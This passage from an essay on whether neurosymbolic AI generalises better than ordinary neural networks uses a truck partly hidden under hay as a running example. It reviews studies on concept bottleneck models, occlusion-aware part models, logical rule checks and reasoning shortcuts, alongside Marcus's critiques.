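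*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly right to attribute the higher September score to the setup. The adapted setup preserves what the model has already worked out, but the model still has to discover how each game works. The low score in the standard setup does show how much these models depend on good memory tools.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position. In the standard setup, such notes are all the model carries forward, so they must contribute something to its performance. In the adapted setup, the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

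Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called these symbolic models "extraordinarily vindicating", while warning that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The result supports his case for explicit symbols, which did help a model deal with unfamiliar situations. But it counts against his view that neural networks have no good way to acquire such abstractions, because nobody gave Astra a notation for each game. OpenAI has not explained how the model works, so it may contain more built-in structure than outsiders know. Still, the simplest reading is that symbols are as valuable as Marcus argued but easier for a network to learn than he expected.

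The critique may be impossible to disprove, because its proponents can attribute a network's failure to a lack of symbols and its success to having acquired them. Marcus suggested a test in 1998 that would avoid this problem. He wrote that a network implements a symbolic program only if both its predictions and its intermediate states match those of the program. Researchers could apply this to Astra by changing one symbol in its notes, such as the player's position, and checking whether its next moves change accordingly.

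ARC-AGI-3 has little to do with recognising trucks. The games have fixed rules and clearly drawn pieces, so a model doesn't have to find a half-hidden object in a cluttered photograph. ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity of the real world. Driving results still give some support to Marcus's warning about outliers, since all seven learned models in Fail2Drive did worse on unfamiliar routes, but Waymo's low crash rate counts against his broader pessimism about driverless cars.

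In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would generalise. He stressed the role of Alpöge's guidance and of two symbolic tools, the proof-checking system Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov.

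The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. A proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859 was also not in anyone's training data. But Marcus is right that combining a neural network with a symbolic checker is the kind of hybrid he has recommended, and that few other fields have a checker like Lean, which can reject a faulty step in a proof. No comparable program can check whether there is a truck under the hay.

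## Tests of systems with explicit parts and rules

Several research groups have built hybrids like those Marcus recommends, often called neurosymbolic systems. A neural network finds named features in a picture, and explicit rules or a simple formula then determine the answer. These systems have done better than ordinary networks on some kinds of unfamiliar input and much worse on others. When they fail, it is often because the network found the wrong features.

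### Three detectors and two rules

An example with invented numbers shows how a rule depends on its detectors. Suppose a program has separate detectors for wheels, a cab and a load area. Each finds its part in 95% of ordinary trucks, but with hay in the way, the load-area detector succeeds only 60% of the time. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, a rule that requires all three parts recognises

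0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 54%

of hay trucks. A rule that requires any two parts recognises 96%. That figure is made up of the 54% where all three detectors succeed, 36% where only the load area is missed, and 6% where only the wheels or only the cab is missed.

The looser rule also lets in more false trucks. Suppose each detector wrongly reports a missing part 5% of the time:

| Object | "Truck" if all three parts | "Truck" if any two parts |
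|---|---|---|
| empty truck | 86% | 99% |
| hay truck | 54% | 96% |
| farm tractor without a trailer | 5% | 91% |
| haystack | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Farm tractors have wheels and cabs, so the looser rule labels nine out of ten of them as trucks. This would be a problem where hay trucks are common, because tractors are common there too.

A program that distinguishes hidden parts from missing ones could reject the tractor and still accept the hay truck, but it needs another detector to recognise that something is covering a part.

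Neither rule can make up for poor detectors. If the hay also hangs over the cab, and the cab detector drops to 60% as well, the looser rule recognises 82% of hay trucks. If the wheel detector drops to 60% too, the figure falls to 65%. Like image classifiers, the detectors learned from examples, so they can fail on unfamiliar pictures.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named features, called concepts, and then predicts the category from those concepts alone. For a photograph of a hay truck, the first stage might output 0.9 for "cab", 0.8 for "wheels" and 0.3 for "load area". The second stage, often just a weighted sum, turns these numbers into a score for each category. A person who notices that the score for "load area" is too low can change it to 1, and the model recalculates its answer.

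In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. A standard network got the species wrong in 17.5% of the test pictures. The best bottleneck model, which learned the concepts and the species together, got 19.9% wrong, and versions that learned them separately got about 24% wrong. On average, the models got individual concepts wrong only 3% of the time. Koh and colleagues report that bottleneck models can be more robust to covariate shift if they have learned the right concepts.

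Labelling 112 concepts in every picture would take 1.3 million judgements. The existing labels were also unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird the majority label for its species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

This would be risky for trucks. Every truck would get the label "load area", even in pictures that don't show the load area. If no other category had that label, "load area" and "truck" would always occur together in the training data. The load-area detector could then learn any cue that predicts trucks, including smooth paint.

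Newer models avoid hand labelling. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested three that take their features from CLIP. Two use concept names, which CLIP's text network compares with the picture. The third uses groups of similar fragments cut from training pictures. The researchers damaged ImageNet's test pictures in ten ways, such as adding noise or masking patches, at five levels of severity.

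At the harshest level, average accuracy fell from between 70% and 75% to between 27% and 35%. The strongest concept, and with it the explanation, changed in 82% to 91% of the pictures. In one milder case, missing pixels weakened the top concept for a cockatoo, and the model classified the bird as an American egret. Masked patches, which are the most like a load of hay, reduced accuracy the least on ImageNet, but it still fell to about 50%.

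Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features without concepts. It was more accurate than all three concept models on clean and damaged pictures. CLIP was otherwise the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the concept layer didn't make the models more robust. Removing the concepts most sensitive to damage and retraining the last layer helped by about one percentage point on ImageNet at medium severity.

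Named concepts let a developer remove a misleading cue by hand. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested this on photographs in which objects appear alongside different things in training and testing, such as beds with cats in training and with dogs in testing. The researchers set the misleading concepts to zero without retraining. Their model then averaged 83.1% accuracy over six such shifts, five points more than a simpler concept model. A developer could do the same with a "hay" concept, but would have to know that hay was the problem.

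Correcting a concept works only if the model's answer depends on its concepts. Some models also pass other information from the picture to the final stage to gain accuracy. According to *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), earlier studies found that such models stay inaccurate on out-of-distribution pictures even after every predicted concept is replaced with the true one. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) presents a design that keeps the internal representation of unfamiliar pictures close to that of familiar ones, which makes corrections much more effective.

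### Models that allow for hidden parts

Compositional part models record where an object's parts are and whether something is covering them, which a list of concepts doesn't. Adam Kortylewski, Alan Yuille and colleagues published a well-known one in 2020 and tested it on vehicles partly covered by other objects.

In this design, a convolutional network first extracts features at each position in the picture. For every category, the model has learned which features usually appear at each position. It also has a general "occluder" model for anything that might be in front of the object. At each position it uses whichever model fits better, so a covered part counts only slightly against the right category. The model learned from ordinary category labels, without labelled parts. It was much more accurate than standard networks on heavily covered vehicles, even when its training images included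 no covered vehicles.

This design is the most promising for the hay truck, but it has a drawback. Suppose 70 positions in the picture show hay and 30 show the cab and wheels, with the following invented scores per position. Scores closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | Hay positions | Cab and wheel positions |
|---|---|---|
| truck | −10 | −2 |
| haystack | −2 | −10 |
| occluder | −4 | −4 |

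Without the occluder model, the truck's total is −760. With it, the total improves to −340, because the hay now counts as something in front of the truck. A category that fits nothing in the picture, such as "boat", would get −400, which is lower than the total for "truck". But "haystack" scores higher than "truck", at −260, because the model can treat the cab and wheels as something in front of a haystack.

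The occluder model therefore solves the problem if the system only has to choose between kinds of vehicle. If "haystack" is also an option, the system needs more knowledge, such as the fact that trucks carry hay. Alternatively, it could report both objects.

### Logical rules as a check

A system can also use rules to check a classifier's answer instead of producing it. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, did this for German traffic signs. Three networks separately predict the type of sign, its colour and its shape. Under the rules, each type must have a particular colour and shape, so a stop sign has to be a red octagon. Of the 1,720 possible combinations, only 43 are valid, one for each type of sign. The system rejects any picture with an invalid combination. For the rest, it uses the networks' confidence, as the simplest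 score-based detectors do.

In one example, the classifier labeled a partly covered sign "Keep Right" with 96% confidence. The other two networks detected a yellow square, but a "Keep Right" sign is a blue circle, so the system rejected the picture. The test counted the rejection as a mistake because the sign belonged to a known category, but the classifier's label was wrong and a driver would want the warning.

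The researchers ran the same kind of test on primates and fruit. The table gives the AUROC:

| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum softmax probability | 99.0% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| average over several networks | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| several networks plus rules | 99.9% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| ViM, a detector without rules | 97.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

On traffic signs, the FPR95 fell from 2.5% to 1.0% with several networks, and to 0.6% after adding the rules. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more than one network. The unfamiliar pictures were easy cases, such as textures and unrelated scenes.

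The rules made detection worse for primates. They came from an existing hierarchy of categories in which, for example, every gibbon is an ape and no ape is a monkey. The outputs of eight networks had to satisfy these rules, and the system rejected many real primates because one of the networks was wrong. If eight detectors are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all eight are right only 66% of the time. Adding detectors and rules makes a system like this reject more images, and eventually nearly all of them.

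The traffic signs needed no extra labelling because the law fixes their colours and shapes, which it does not do for trucks. Still, a rule such as "a haystack has no wheels" could catch the error in the hay truck example, even if only one wheel were visible. The rule would also reject a correct label for a haystack with a tractor parked beside it, unless the system knew which object the wheel belonged to.

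### Checking "wheels more than wings"

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used CLIP to check another network, a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into ten categories, including "truck". People had listed the features relevant to each category, which for trucks were "wheels", "text", "metallic", "rectangular", "long" and "tall".

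For a picture of a truck, ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers. A learned formula translates them into the numbers CLIP uses, and the program measures how similar the result is to CLIP's representations of the words "wheels" and "wings". If the similarity to "wheels" is higher, the statement "wheels more than wings" is true. With 18 features there are 324 such comparisons, 72 of which pair a feature that trucks should have with one they shouldn't. The program flags the picture if its pattern of true and false statements is closer to the patterns for earlier mistakes than to those for earlier correct answers.

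For trucks, it caught 80% of the mistakes but also flagged 39% of the correct answers. These numbers are very uncertain because the test included only about 41 mistakes across all ten categories, a quarter of the 163 the network made. The paper's overall detection rate of 16% is also inconsistent with its rates for the individual categories, all of which are at least 50%.

The comparisons were more useful for finding out why the network failed. It got 28 trucks wrong, 22 of which CLIP recognised. In 8 of the 22, the network's internal description of the picture was already wrong, with comparisons involving wheels and text among the most affected. In the other 14, the description was good enough for CLIP to recognise a truck from it, so the fault was in the last layer. A developer whose network fails on hay trucks could use the same comparisons to find out whether retraining the last layer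 might be enough.

The study tested the check on ordinary mistakes and maliciously altered pictures, but not on unfamiliar objects. The check might fail on a hay truck, because "hairy" is one of the 18 features and CLIP could well match hay with it. CLIP was also more accurate than the network it was checking (98.8% versus 96.7%). Using CLIP as the classifier would be simpler, although Hu and colleagues say it needs too much computation to run all the time.

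### Right answers from wrong concepts

Labelling concepts is expensive, so many neurosymbolic systems learn them only from the final answer. Training adjusts the concept detectors until the rules give the right label. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research) that this can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which a system follows its rules and gets the labels right, but its concepts mean the wrong things.

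Their main example is a car with the rule

Stop if Pedestrian or RedLight

Suppose the car is at a red light with nobody on the road. The detectors give a red light a probability of 90% and a pedestrian 20%. If these are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 92%. Now suppose the detectors have learned the concepts the wrong way round, so the "pedestrian" detector outputs 90% and the "red light" detector outputs 20%. The probability of "stop" is still 92% and the loss is the same, so nothing in training favours the correct meanings, however many pictures there are.

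The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose a developer puts the same detectors in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. When there are people on the road, the system detects a "red light" and drives on.

A rule for trucks that requires a cab, wheels and a load area has the same weakness. *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that counts the possible shortcuts before training. For a rule with three conditions joined by "and", the program found six solutions, even when the training data included every combination. Six is also the number of ways to assign three names to three features.

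Mixing up the names doesn't matter as long as the rule requires all three parts. But real training data doesn't include every combination. If every truck in the data has a smooth painted load area and nothing else does, all three detectors could learn to respond to smooth paint. The system would then miss every hay truck, even though its written definition of a truck is correct.

The benchmark also tested five kinds of system on simulated traffic scenes, then changed the rules as in the ambulance example. The scores are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 being perfect:

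| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions after the rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (probabilistic logic) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

When the rules changed, performance dropped much less for the two systems with logical rules than for the ordinary network, but it dropped least for the network using CLIP. The concept bottleneck model scored highest on concepts because it had about 700 pictures with concept labels, but it still scored only 0.61. The ordinary network and the one using CLIP don't output concepts, so the researchers had to extract them with a separate method, which can add errors. The test changed the rules but not how the objects looked, so it provides little evidence about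 how the systems would handle a truck carrying hay.

Reasoning shortcuts also occur with real photographs. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) studied a system trained to name plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. They took pictures of plants that this system named correctly and a general-purpose model using the same rules did not. People disagreed with the trained system's description of the edge in 59% of cases and of the shape in 60%. The system had apparently learned to misdescribe leaves in whatever way led to the right name. People didn't agree very well with one another either, so some of these features may not be visible in the pictures.

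Bortolotti and colleagues say that labeling the concepts is the only general and certain way to prevent reasoning shortcuts. Other methods, such as training on several tasks that use the same concepts, make shortcuts less likely.

### Neurosymbolic systems against ordinary networks

The most direct comparison is *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022), which tested two kinds of system that answer questions about photographs. An end-to-end system is a single network that takes the picture and the question and outputs an answer. The neurosymbolic system uses one network to list the objects in the picture and their relations, and another to translate the question into a short program, which the computer runs on the list.

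Suppose the question is "What is the truck carrying?" If the list contains a truck, some hay and the relation "carrying", the program finds the truck, follows the relation and answers "hay". If the first network has listed a haystack and two wheels but no truck, the program has no truck from which to follow the relation.

The table shows accuracy before and after each change. The end-to-end network is not the same one in every row.

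| Change | End-to-end | Neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|
| another object in the question | 89.1% → 73.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| relevant pictures mixed with unrelated ones | 72.1% → 52.5% | 70.9% → 70.8% |
| new combination of counting and attributes | 62.6% → 58.7% | 72.4% → 70.9% |
| photographs and questions from another collection | 81.8% → 78.7% | 60.1% → 8.3% |

The neurosymbolic system's performance hardly changed in the first three rows, as Marcus's argument predicts. Those tests changed the question or the mix of pictures, but the objects looked much as they did in training. In the last row, the photographs came from a new source, and the system's performance collapsed.

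In the 40 examples that Zhu and colleagues checked, more than three quarters of the programs were correct, so the programs were mostly not the cause of the failures. For 80% of the open questions in the new collection, the program looked up an object that wasn't on the list. Sometimes the network had missed the object, and sometimes it had given it another name, such as "bed" for "mattress". The hay truck resembles this last test more than the others, because the unfamiliar part is the picture.

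The neurosymbolic system also needed far more labelling than the end-to-end networks, which needed only questions and answers. The neurosymbolic system required a list of objects and relations for every training picture and a program for every training question. The second collection had neither, so the researchers couldn't train the system on it.

Vision-language models can find the objects without this labelling. Stein and colleagues replaced the specially trained networks in such systems with general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept the rules. When they added slight noise to pictures of handwritten formulas, accuracy fell by 21 points with a trained network and by 6 with a general-purpose model. For pictures of leaves, it fell by 11 points and 6 points respectively. But on the original leaf pictures, the best trained system was 31 points more accurate, partly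 because of its useful misdescriptions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are much less capable than the models of late 2026, so a current model would probably find the parts more reliably.

Explicit structure succeeds most clearly when the symbols are easy to recognise and the reasoning is long. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives the examples of adding numbers longer than those in training and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks. Similarly, Stein and colleagues found that adding a program made Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers more accurate than prompting alone, with the clearest advantage on questions that needed many steps. Deciding whether a picture shows a truck takes very few steps, so a program can add little once a model has found the cab, the wheels and the bed under the hay.
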